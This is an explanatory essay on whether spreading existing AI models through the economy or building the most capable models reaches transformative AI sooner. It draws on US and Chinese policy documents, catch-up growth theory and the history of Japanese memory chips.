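# Diffusion-first or frontier-first: which strategy reaches transformative AI sooner

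## The question, the two strategies and how use could feed capability

Governments and companies that want powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have to divide money, chips and people between building better models and getting existing ones used. A frontier-first strategy prioritizes building the most capable models in the world. A diffusion-first strategy prioritizes spreading today's models through factories, offices, hospitals and government, because its supporters expect wider use to lead to more capable models. Commentators usually call the United States frontier-first and China diffusion-first, which is partly accurate, though there are many exceptions.

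Diffusion can be useful without producing a better model, because a hospital, for example, benefits from the model it already has. Some advocates also claim that wide use generates enough data, revenue and skilled engineers to bring a country to the frontier, the best performance anyone has yet reached. If this effect is strong, a country that spreads AI first might also be the first to reach transformative AI, but if it is weak, the country stays behind for as long as the race lasts.

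### What transformative AI means

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a lot of room for judgment and added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition. It can do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, can become the main driver of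 such a transition.

Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers to the definition pictured something much smaller than Open Philanthropy meant, closer to the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular discussion. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and on those measures the industrial revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

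Forecasters can't use any of this to tell, at the time, whether transformative AI has arrived. Someone living in 1790 could not have known that an industrial revolution was under way, and the credit that Karnofsky's scientist test requires comes long after the event. Forecasters therefore need a proxy that people can check at the time, and a natural candidate is AI that can do most AI research. Testers can give a system the tasks a research team did last month and measure how many it completes. This proxy overlaps with Karnofsky's scientist test, and AI that improves AI would probably bring the other routes closer.

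This test favors the frontier-first strategy, though, because AI research happens inside a few laboratories, and a country could pass while its farms and hospitals had hardly changed. Karnofsky's rough definition requires a transformed economy, and therefore some diffusion, so a diffusion-first country may well do better by that definition.

### The case for each strategy

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, contains one of the fullest statements of the frontier case. It argues that more compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, which in turn get more out of every chip. This cycle speeds up as AI models take over part of the research. Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, the year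 by which the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. It names four fronts of competition with China (model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and ranks intelligence highest, partly because better models win more customers. The diffusion case depends on the reverse effect, in which wider use leads to better models.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells frontier models and wants Washington to tighten the limits on its Chinese rivals' chips. The forecast lead also depends on those limits. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a follower can copy most of what the leader finds within months, compounding would give the leader a much shorter lead than the argument predicts.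 Anthropic also concedes that "intelligence alone is not sufficient" and that China could gain advantages that outweigh its weaker models if it put near-frontier models to work faster.

The American government's position is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration described a race for global dominance and insisted that America must both have the most powerful AI systems and lead the world in applying them. The fuller text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), identifies today's bottleneck as slow adoption by large, established organisations, not necessarily a shortage of models.

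Chinese policy starts with adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI Plus programme for putting AI into nearly every industry. It expected demand for new applications to lead to scientific breakthroughs. Ten days later, the Economic Daily gave the clearest description of the mechanism in *Promoting the Steady and Sustained Development of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025). It said that new uses generate large amounts of valuable data, the data improve the models, and better models lead to further uses, creating a flywheel. The newspaper did not estimate how fast this happens.

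*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several Western sympathisers with the diffusion-first strategy. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, has distracted American firms. Jack Shanahan and Kevin Frazier want the United States to move closer to China's approach, and Mike Froman asks whether the country is pursuing the wrong goal. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin adds the economic argument that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes from whoever builds the best model to whoever deploys AI best.

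Most of these writers do not claim that diffusion leads to transformative AI sooner. Graylin denies that there is a finish line. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, attributes to Beijing the view that the dominant AI power may not own the most powerful model. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. These arguments would hold even if use did nothing to improve capability. The stronger claim, that use feeds capability, rests on the flywheel and on a cautious statement by CSIS analysts that early productivity gains may enable later advances in models and infrastructure.

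### Where the labels stop fitting

The labels fit government policy better than they fit companies. American developers pursue the frontier but also sell access to their models, and Chan notes that they earn far more direct revenue from this than Chinese firms do. Several Chinese developers pursue the frontier too. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the heads of two Chinese start-ups, Moonshot and Zhipu, have both declared that their mission is AGI through ever larger language models, and the central government has not yet settled on one approach. Xi Jinping's instructions include elements of both strategies. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) records his call for AI development "strongly oriented toward applications", as well as for stronger basic research and mastery of high-end chips.

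It is also not certain that the diffusion-first country leads in diffusion. CSIS compared three surveys. In one from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. A McKinsey survey of March 2025 put Greater China and North America almost level, at 56 and 57 per cent. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. The surveys measure different things, which is partly why it is hard to call either country the leader.

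The strategies are hard to judge by their results because China's emphasis on adoption is partly a response to scarcity. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and American export controls also keep the best chips out of China. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) puts China about half a year behind the most advanced American models. A country short of chips would trail under either strategy, so the gap can't be attributed simply to diffusing first.

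### Two meanings of "sooner"

A strategy can help a country reach transformative AI before its rival, or it can help the world reach it earlier. If countries A and B arrive in years T(A) and T(B), the country with the earlier year wins, and the world's date is that year, min(T(A), T(B)).

Suppose, with invented figures, that A would reach transformative AI in 2034 and B in 2036 if both put the frontier first. If B instead puts diffusion first, earns more from its customers, and publishes its models and methods, it gets there in 2035. A's researchers then use the published methods and get there in 2033. B's strategy brings transformative AI to the world a year sooner, but A still reaches it first. Such spillover is plausible. Graylin expects most advances from China's openly published models to flow quickly into American ones.

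In the reverse case, B stays with the frontier and keeps its date of 2036, while A turns to diffusion, devotes its chips to customers and slips to 2037. B gets there first, and the world reaches transformative AI two years later than it otherwise would have.

A government that fears a rival cares mostly about the order in which countries reach transformative AI, while anyone asking how long the world has to prepare cares about when it first arrives. Copying bears only on the first concern, because a follower that closes the gap purely by imitation reaches transformative AI sooner itself but doesn't change when it first arrives.

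### Three return channels

The data channel begins when a company puts a model to work on real tasks. The system records what users asked, what the model did, and ideally whether the result held up, such as whether the code ran or an engineer rejected the design. The developer sorts these records and trains the next version on them, and the improved version attracts more users and harder tasks. Each step can fail. Customers may forbid the use of their records, or the records may lack any sign of success or failure. Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, often don't get the records at all because, as Graylin points out, they cannot track detailed usage on other people's machines. So the fastest form of diffusion may return the least data. The data may also be too narrow. CSIS expects its volume to yield advances in narrow disciplines, but a model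 that has learned a great deal about inspecting welds is not obviously closer to doing AI research.

The revenue channel is more direct. The money left after covering the cost of serving customers buys chips for research and larger training runs. Growing sales also persuade investors to put in money before the profits arrive. Anthropic counts revenue and financing among America's main advantages. A diffusion-first strategy that gives models away weakens this channel because, as Osaji observes, downloadable models are harder to charge for. Revenue also helps only if the developer can find chips to buy.

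The slowest way use could feed capability is through engineers. Companies that deploy AI hire people to fit models to their work, and those people learn where models break, how to test them and how to run them cheaply. Some later join model developers or build tools that researchers use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of rising powers around this kind of broad engineering skill. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), which American Affairs quotes, describes the centre of gravity in AI moving from a few elite researchers to an "army of tinkerers" with just enough expertise to apply the technology. Lee meant that as a reason to back the tinkerers, but skill in applying a model and skill in inventing a better one may overlap only a little. They overlap most plainly in efficiency, since an engineer who halves the compute needed to answer a customer frees chips for research.

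### What serving customers costs

Inference, which means running a trained model for its users, draws on the same stock of chips as training and experiments, and a chip serving customers cannot run research at the same time. Anthropic lists both uses among the demands on its compute. Diffusion therefore takes compute away from capability research immediately, while any benefit to capability comes later.

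In a simple example, two developers each have 100 units of chips. One sells widely, uses 50 units to serve customers, and earns enough to add 60 units a year. The other sells nothing, uses all 100 units for research, and raises no new money.

| Year | Seller's chips | Seller's research that year | Seller's research to date | Non-seller's research to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
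| 2 | 160 | 110 | 160 | 200 |
| 3 | 220 | 170 | 330 | 300 |

The seller pulls ahead in the third year, on the generous assumption that customers never want more than 50 units. If they always take half of the seller's chips, it doesn't pull ahead until the fifth year. If export controls or a shortage stop the seller from buying chips at all, it does half as much research every year and never catches up. The time horizon matters as much as the rates. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a seller that starts in 2026 and takes three to five years to pull ahead is too late. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and a horizon that long leaves room for the seller to win. A rival with rich investors would shift the balance back, since it could buy chips without customers.

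### Learning curves

Advocates of building an industry through use often appeal to the learning curve, the observation that unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The formula is

unit cost = a × N^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit, N is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20 per cent fall, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth about 51 and the thousandth about 11. Aircraft planners knew this case as the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" or the "Minus One-third Curve", the names that appear in RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*.

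Each further 20 per cent reduction takes more production than the last. A producer that has made 10 units needs to make 10 more, while one that has made 1,000 needs to make another 1,000. A latecomer with a large home market can thus come down the curve quickly, which is much of the attraction for a country like China.

The idea goes back to *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) by Theodore Wright, an engineer at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company. Wright studied the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, not the cost of the latest one, though the two fall at nearly the same rate once output is large. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that policymakers have often treated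 the relationship as causal and used it to justify large public support for an industry. But low prices also raise sales, so cost and cumulative output can move together even where nobody learns from practice. In AI, the price of running a model may fall because a research laboratory found a better algorithm, with use growing afterwards. Even a causal curve describes the cost of making something that people already know how to make. Cheaper inference frees chips and widens the market, which feeds the revenue channel, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the best one available.

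## What catch-up growth theory predicts

Since the 1960s, economists have studied the closely related problem of how a country or firm that is behind gains on the leader by adopting existing techniques. Their basic model is simple enough to work through by hand. In it, absorbing what the leader has already done is separate from doing something the leader hasn't, a distinction that advocates of diffusion tend to blur. A follower that only absorbs ends up growing as fast as the leader but stays a fixed distance behind.

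### The model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that American farmers with more schooling adopted profitable new methods earlier because they could understand the farm journals and tell promising ideas from poor ones. They thought less-educated farmers were wise to wait until better-educated friends had profited from a technique. Their model distinguishes the theoretical level of technology, T, which people would be using if every known technique spread instantly, from the level in practice, A. Later economists applied the model to countries, with T as the leader's level and A as the follower's.

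Nelson and Phelps's first model put practice a fixed time behind theory, with education shortening the delay. People talk about AI similarly when they say that one country is six months behind another. But Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable that the lag didn't depend on how profitable the unused techniques were. In the version economists still use, the follower's speed depends on how much it has left to absorb.

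The leader's level grows at a constant rate g, the frontier growth rate, so T(t) = T(0) × e^(gt). For the follower,

growth rate of A = c × (T − A)/A

where (T − A)/A is the gap measured against the follower's own level and c is the catch-up rate. If the leader stood still, a follower with a c of 1.27 a year would close about 72 per cent of the gap in the first year and 72 per cent of the remainder in the second. For farmers, c rose with education. For an AI developer it would cover anything that helps it absorb other people's work, such as engineers who can reproduce a published method, chips to run it on, or access to a stronger model for distillation.

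Call the relative gap x, so that the leader grows at g and the follower at cx. When x is large, the follower grows faster and the gap narrows, which slows the follower down. When x is small, the leader grows faster and the gap widens, which speeds the follower up. The two growth rates match only when cx = g, so in the long run

(T − A)/A = g/c, and therefore T/A = 1 + g/c.

The time lag follows from this. If the leader stood L years ago where the follower stands now, it has since grown by a factor of e^(gL). That factor must equal T/A, which gives

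L = ln(1 + g/c)/g.

A higher c brings the follower closer to the leader but never level with it, because growth from absorption shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. Growth economists usually think of this process in decades, since national productivity rises by a few per cent a year, but in a faster field it takes much less time. The follower's level relative to the leader approaches its long-run value at a rate of c + g a year, so with g = 1 and c = 1.27, about 90 per cent of any deviation from that value disappears within a year. A follower that permanently raised its catch-up rate would therefore get most of the benefit in the first year and gain little more ground after that.

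Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, gave the follower some innovation of its own. With d for the own-innovation rate,

growth rate of A = d + c × (T − A)/A

and the gap settles at (g − d)/c. If d equals g, the gap shrinks towards zero, and if d exceeds g, the follower passes. Suppose g = 1 and c = 1.27, and a follower that has only ever copied raises d from 0 to 1.2. It draws level in about 14 months. From then on it is the leader, the catch-up term drops out of its growth, and the old leader can start copying. Benhabib and Spiegel conclude that, as long as these rates stay put, the country with the highest own-innovation rate takes the lead within a finite time. A head start wears off, and so does any advantage from copying well.

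### Months behind and times ahead

The figures below are illustrative. If g is 1, the leader's index grows continuously at 100 per cent a year, which multiplies it by 2.72 each year. If c is 1.27, the lag is then seven months, close to VandeHei's estimate that China was half a year behind. If the follower innovates, g − d replaces g inside the logarithm of the lag formula.

| Case | g | c | d | Leader's level ÷ follower's | Lag in months |
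|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1.27 | 0 | 1.79 | 7.0 |
| Follower copies twice as fast | 1 | 2.54 | 0 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Follower also innovates | 1 | 1.27 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Frontier moves twice as fast | 2 | 1.27 | 0 | 2.57 | 5.7 |
| Frontier and copying both double | 2 | 2.54 | 0 | 1.79 | 3.5 |

When the frontier speeds up, the lag drops from 7.0 months to 5.7, but the leader goes from 1.79 times the follower's level to 2.57 times, because each month of lag now represents twice as much progress. In the last row, the lag halves but the capability gap stays the same. If AI research automation speeds up the frontier, reported lags could shrink year after year while the followers fall further behind in what their models can do.

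Suppose transformative AI arrives at 1,000 times the leader's present level. At g = 1, the leader gets there in 6.9 years and the follower seven months later. At g = 2, the leader gets there in 3.5 years and the follower 5.7 months later. The lag in months is how long the leader has the technology to itself, while the multiple is how much more the leader can do at any given moment, which is probably what a defence ministry cares about.

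A lag in months is also much easier to measure than a ratio of capabilities. AI capability has no agreed unit, so a ratio such as 1.79 would change with the choice of test or scale. To estimate a lag, an analyst only has to find the date when the leader reached the follower's current score, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that date. This is a good reason to quote lags, even though they can mislead about capability.

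In the second and third rows, both followers trail the leader by exactly four months, but one copies very fast and invents nothing, while the other copies at the old speed and makes progress on its own at half the leader's rate. Nobody could tell them apart from the lag alone. Suppose the leader stops publishing, blocks distillation, and keeps its best models private for a year, so that c falls to zero. The pure copier makes no progress and ends the year 16 months behind, while the follower with its own research ends it about 10 months behind. How a follower fares when it loses access to the leader's work is therefore much better evidence about d than a consistently short lag.

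### What diffusion has to earn back

In these terms, the compute that a diffusion-first strategy uses to serve customers usually lowers d at first, and the strategy has to make up for this through higher c or, later, higher d. Suppose the frontier has g = 1 and serving customers lowers a follower's d from 0.5 to 0.4. The numerator of (g − d)/c rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so c must rise by a fifth to keep the gap the same. If d instead falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the numerator doubles, and c must double too. The closer d is to g, the larger the proportional rise in c needed to offset the same loss.

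The model also gives some support to diffusion-first. Nelson and Phelps showed that the benefit of absorbing technology well rises with the speed of the frontier. In the starting case, a 1 per cent rise in c lifts the follower's long-run level by about 0.44 per cent; if the frontier moves twice as fast, the gain is about 0.61 per cent. A country that expects AI to accelerate and can't match the leader's research budget therefore has a sound reason to invest in engineers who can pick up new methods quickly. This makes it a better follower, though, and the methods it absorbs have to come from the frontier. Deploying last year's model more widely counts only if it helps developers take up this year's model faster.

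### Who gets to catch up

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the optimistic case for latecomers in 1962. As Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) summarise it in *Technology and Economic Development*, countries behind the frontier can grow faster than those at it because they can adopt techniques that leaders had to invent. Gerschenkron was interested in the spurts of rapid growth that this allows. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the idea with firms that pay for every technique they adopt, and found that it also keeps a country's position relative to the frontier stable. A country that grew more slowly than the frontier for long enough would fall so far behind that adoption became very easy, and its growth would pick up again. A country that grew faster would run short of techniques to adopt, and its growth would slow. Better schools, management and institutions move a country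 closer to the frontier and speed up its growth while it catches up, but its long-run growth rate is still the frontier's.

Moses Abramovitz, an economist at Stanford, doubted that backwardness alone could produce a growth spurt. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), he argued that a country has strong potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He used "social capability" to mean technical competence together with political, commercial and financial institutions that can organise and pay for large enterprises, and conceded that no one knew quite how to measure it. In the model, social capability belongs mostly in c.

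The historical record supports part of the theory. Abramovitz compared estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. Among the 15 countries other than the United States, the spread of productivity levels (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.5 to 0.15, and the countries that started lowest grew fastest almost without exception (a rank correlation of −0.97). But as a group they made no net gain on the United States over the whole century, and most of the convergence came in the 25 years after the Second World War. Abramovitz also pointed out that the sample was biased in the theory's favour because it included only countries that had succeeded in industrialising, and he thought a wider sample was unlikely to converge in the same way.

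Benhabib and Spiegel examined a wider one, covering 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They allowed for the possibility that distant technology is harder to adopt, perhaps because it suits an economy with far more capital or skill. This means measuring the gap against the leader's level, not the follower's:

growth rate of A = d + c × (T − A)/T

The change limits how fast the follower can grow. Since (T − A)/T can never exceed 1, the follower can never grow faster than c + d, and if g is higher than that, the follower keeps falling further behind. With g = 1, c = 1.27 and d = 0, the leader settles at 4.7 times the follower's level, a lag of about 19 months. If g doubles to 2, the gap keeps growing, whereas in the original model the same acceleration shortened the lag.

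Their data favoured this less forgiving version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that line, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel did not present this as a formal test, and the high success rate is less impressive than it sounds because they had estimated the threshold from the same countries. By 1995 they found only four countries below the line: Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger. No serious contender in AI, including China, is short of schooling in this sense. An AI developer could still face a similar barrier, for instance if the leader's methods worked only on chip clusters that it could not buy.

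Abramovitz argued that the United States' large markets and abundant resources suited the technology of the time, which rewarded scale and used a lot of capital and materials. Follower countries could read about mass production but could not use it well. Training frontier models also rewards scale, so a follower short of compute may gain less from a published method than its engineers' skill would suggest.

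### Does copying slow the frontier down?

In the basic model, the frontier technology level T grows at rate g whatever the follower does, so copying can't change when transformative AI first arrives. Several economists have since extended the model so that the follower can affect the leader.

Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, assumed that copying is cheaper than inventing over some range but becomes more expensive as a follower runs out of things to copy. This rising cost slows followers as they approach the leader. They also found that where intellectual property rights are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. If distillation lets a rival sell a near-equal model at a fraction of the price, the leader may earn less from each advance and invest less in the next one. Copying would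 then both raise c and lower g. Both changes would narrow the gap, but transformative AI would come later for everyone.

A follower's catch-up can also affect the leader. Abramovitz noted that knowledge starts to flow both ways as gaps narrow, because a country that is behind on average can lead in particular branches of industry, and the old leader can borrow from it. Competition can also push the leader to do more research. But Abramovitz warned that an industry finds it harder to advance the frontier when its own growth slows, so losing customers to a follower may hurt the leader. The theory doesn't determine whether the total effect is positive or negative, and it may well differ between a follower that publishes its methods and one that only borrows from others.

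### How followers have overtaken

Abramovitz observed that the simple catch-up hypothesis does not allow for a change of leader, yet the United States overtook Britain. He suggested that catching up can itself strengthen social capability, as firms and schools learn from using advanced technology, and that a follower might move ahead in this way, though he did not measure the effect. This is the closest the older growth literature comes to the claim behind diffusion-first. In the model, it means that absorbing technology for long enough raises d as well as c.

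*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) gives a different explanation, which begins with the follower at a disadvantage. In its model, two countries can make manufactured goods, and workers become more productive the more their country has made. The leader makes more, learns more and pulls further ahead. Learning by use, the effect on which diffusion-first depends, therefore entrenches the country that already has the larger industry. In AI, this would favour the developers with the most demanding users and the most usable records of those users' work, and those developers may be in the country with the better models.

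The lead ends when a new technology appears that is better in the long run but worse at first. Firms in the leading country have long experience with the old method and pay high wages, so each would lose by switching. Firms in the lagging country have little experience to give up and pay lower wages, so they adopt the new method, learn it, and eventually overtake the leaders. Brezis and colleagues cite the eighteenth-century Dutch, who had little reason to leave shipping, banking and trade for cotton spinning, while the poorer English took it up.

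"Leapfrogging in International Competition" lists four conditions for a lagging country to overtake the leader. The difference in wage costs between them must be large. The new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers at first. Experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one. And the new technology must eventually be substantially better.

The four conditions don't all seem to hold in AI at present. Frontier developers pay enormous salaries, but their largest expense is compute, which is no cheaper for a follower under export controls. Experience in running large clusters and gathering data would probably carry over to many successors of today's language models. American laboratories are also searching for those successors, whereas the firms in the model have no reason to adopt a method that is initially worse, because what they learned from it would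 spill over to their competitors. A breakthrough that made most existing experience worthless would reopen the race. Wide use of the old models could supply a country with engineers and money for that race, but would otherwise do little to prepare it.

### Staying with imitation too long

A country may also need different institutions for copying than for inventing. In the framework of Acemoglu and colleagues, economies far from the frontier focus on adoption and those near it shift towards innovation. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, had earlier studied how that shift can go wrong. A country far behind does well with what they call an investment-based strategy, investing heavily through established firms and managers. Close to the frontier, choosing the best firms and people matters more, so younger firms and shorter business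 relationships work better.

Countries may abandon the investment-based strategy too early, so investment subsidies or limits on competition can help them for a while. But these policies also make a country more likely to get stuck in that strategy and never reach the frontier. In the 2002 working-paper version, this is even more likely where firms that profit from the policies can bribe politicians to keep them.

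A seven-month lag probably puts a country in the range where this shift matters. A programme that pays established companies to install AI could raise c considerably, but it would hold d down if it also kept directing research money to those companies instead of new laboratories. A government could instead subsidise adoption and still let new laboratories compete freely, in which case the two strategies would conflict much less.

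### Ding and the economic payoff of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives the best-known scholarly argument for paying attention to diffusion. Ding argues that the technologies that decide which countries overtake others economically during industrial revolutions are general-purpose ones, such as electricity or computers. These raise productivity only after decades of spreading through many industries, so the country that spreads them most widely gains most, whether or not it invented them. A broad supply of engineers with ordinary competence and good connections to researchers helps most. The usual account instead holds that a country wins by dominating the newest industries, where it can collect large profits before others catch on.

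Ding's cases include the American rise before the First World War, which came from spreading machine-based production widely while Germany led in much of the new science-based industry. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in important parts of the electronics industry but failed to overtake the United States, where computing spread further through the economy. Three cases can't settle a general theory, and each result could have other explanations. Still, the Japanese case counts against the assumption that leadership in a prominent industry brings economic leadership.

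In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding applied the idea to China and found that China ranked far better on measures of innovation than on how widely new technology spread. Ding compared China with the postwar Soviet Union, which had impressive science but a poor record of putting it to use, and concluded that observers had overrated China's prospects. This casts doubt on the common picture of China as the natural diffusion power. But the evidence predates the AI Plus programme, which targets this weakness, and the surveys that CSIS compared disagree on which country is now ahead in using AI.

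The theory is about national power and long-run growth, so it doesn't predict who reaches the frontier first. A country's best model may trail the world's best, and its everyday practice trails its own best model. Ding's argument concerns the second gap. China could close it by putting a model seven months behind the frontier to good use in every factory, and grow faster than the United States for a generation without its best model gaining on the frontier. The American case suggests that a country can take the economic lead before it leads in science. Faster growth would help research later, by making the economy rich enough to fund more of it. That may be enough to raise d if transformative AI is decades away, but if it is a few years away, the extra growth will hardly have begun to fund laboratories.

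Evidence that diffusion made a country richer doesn't show that it brought the country to the frontier. That depends on whether diffusion raised c, d, or neither in each industry. If it raised c, the follower should have matched each new advance sooner, though the leader still made it first. If it raised d, the follower should have produced advances that the leader then had to copy, and kept improving after losing access to the leader's technology. If it raised neither, the country may have more factories and customers but be as far behind the leader as before.

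## Semiconductors: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China

Semiconductors are a good place to look for a rise in c or d, because chips come in generations and most companies announce when they first ship each new generation. Governments in Asia have also spent decades helping chipmakers increase output, partly in the hope that technical leadership would follow.

DRAM chips hold a computer's working data, and logic chips do the computing. Each generation of DRAM usually held four times as many bits as the one before, from 4 kilobits (4K) in the early 1970s to 64 megabits (64M) in the 1990s. Logic generations are named after the width of the lines on the chip, and the names run from about 3 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1970s to a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), although the recent ones no longer match any real dimension. Factories make both kinds of chip on silicon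 discs called wafers, and the yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

With practice, chipmakers improve mainly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) report that as much as 90 per cent of output can be defective early in a generation, and that this can fall below 10 per cent with experience. Because the cost of processing a wafer stays about the same, the cost of each working chip falls to about a ninth.

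### Japan takes the lead in memory

Japan's chipmakers started with licensed foreign technology. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) describes how, from the 1950s, the trade ministry, MITI, decided which firms could buy licences, guaranteed the payments, and forced changes in Japan's favour in 40 per cent of the agreements it reviewed. By the mid-1970s the large electronics firms were developing their own DRAMs, but according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan they were behind the Americans in both the 4K and 16K generations.

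The state then paid for research on future generations of chips. NTT, the public telephone company, began a development project in 1975, and a joint research association of chip companies ran from 1976 to 1980. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* puts the government's contribution to the association at $300 million. The member companies ran a shared laboratory for fundamental technology but kept competing on products.

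In 1980, Japanese companies had about 25 per cent of the world chip market and American companies more than half. Japanese companies overtook American ones in 64K DRAMs in 1981, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and by 1987 they had 80 per cent of the whole DRAM market. The museum's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* puts the share as high as 90 per cent, so the exact peak is uncertain. The American decline made many people wonder whether the country was losing its lead in science-based industry (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999). Intel, which had built its early business on memory, lost $173 million in 1986 and gave up DRAMs (Rumelt, *Intel's Fall From Grace*).

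Japan's technical lag was shorter than one would infer from its market share. Irwin and Klenow cite Finan and Amundsen's estimate that American and Japanese firms both started making 16K chips in 1978, with yields of about 2 per cent. By 1982 Japanese firms had a yield of 39 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for American firms, although the Japanese had the smaller market share. Japan had therefore gone from perhaps a year or two behind in the mid-1970s to slightly ahead by the early 1980s.

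If those yields are right, volume can't be the main explanation, because the firms with lower volume improved faster. Rumelt points to more automated factories and heavier spending on process control. Irwin and Klenow also quote the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who thought Japanese firms could not have come from so far behind so quickly unless NTT had passed them its 64K and 256K technology. The joint association's contribution is harder to isolate. Kiyoo Itoh of Hitachi had invented one of the most important circuit designs in 1974, two years before the association existed.

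Japan's own-innovation rate, d, clearly rose, since its firms led in 64K DRAMs and again in 256K DRAMs. Domestic use of computers doesn't explain the rise. Much of the demand came from American computer makers, which bought Japanese DRAMs for their quality. The United States used computers more heavily than Japan but still lost the lead in DRAMs, one of the main components of computers.

### How much chipmakers learn from volume

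In the 1980s many people in Washington believed that subsidies had helped Japanese firms move down the learning curve quickly, and that lost production experience would handicap American firms in every later generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow, economists at the University of Chicago, tested this with unpublished quarterly data from the consultancy Dataquest on prices and each firm's shipments for seven DRAM generations, from 4K to 16M, between 1974 and 1992. The data covered the 32 firms that sold on the open market, so they left out IBM, which made memory for its own computers.

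They had no data on what it cost each firm to make a chip, so they inferred it. They assumed that each firm chooses its output knowing that more output lowers the price. A firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip, is then

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share/1.8)

where 1.8 measures how strongly demand responds to price. If a chip sells for $10 and a firm has 18 per cent of the market, its marginal cost is $9. This figure is net of the future savings the firm expects from the practice it gains today. Irwin and Klenow then estimated how cost fell with experience, which they defined roughly as

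experience = own past output + s × other firms' past output

with separate values of s for firms in the same country and firms abroad.

On average, cost fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A firm learned on average 0.28 times as much from a chip made by another firm in the same country as from one it made itself, and 0.32 times as much from a chip made by a foreign firm. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, and knowledge spread as easily between countries as within them.

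With those numbers, a latecomer has a fairly small cost disadvantage. Suppose the world has made 1,000 million chips of one generation, 100 million of them by an established firm. With s at 0.3, that firm's experience is 100 + 0.3 × 900 = 370, while a newcomer that has made none starts with 300. At a 20 per cent learning rate, the newcomer's cost is only about 7 per cent higher. This case is idealised, since a real newcomer must also buy a factory and get its first wafers to work, but it shows that even a small weight on other firms' output can matter a lot when they make most of the chips.

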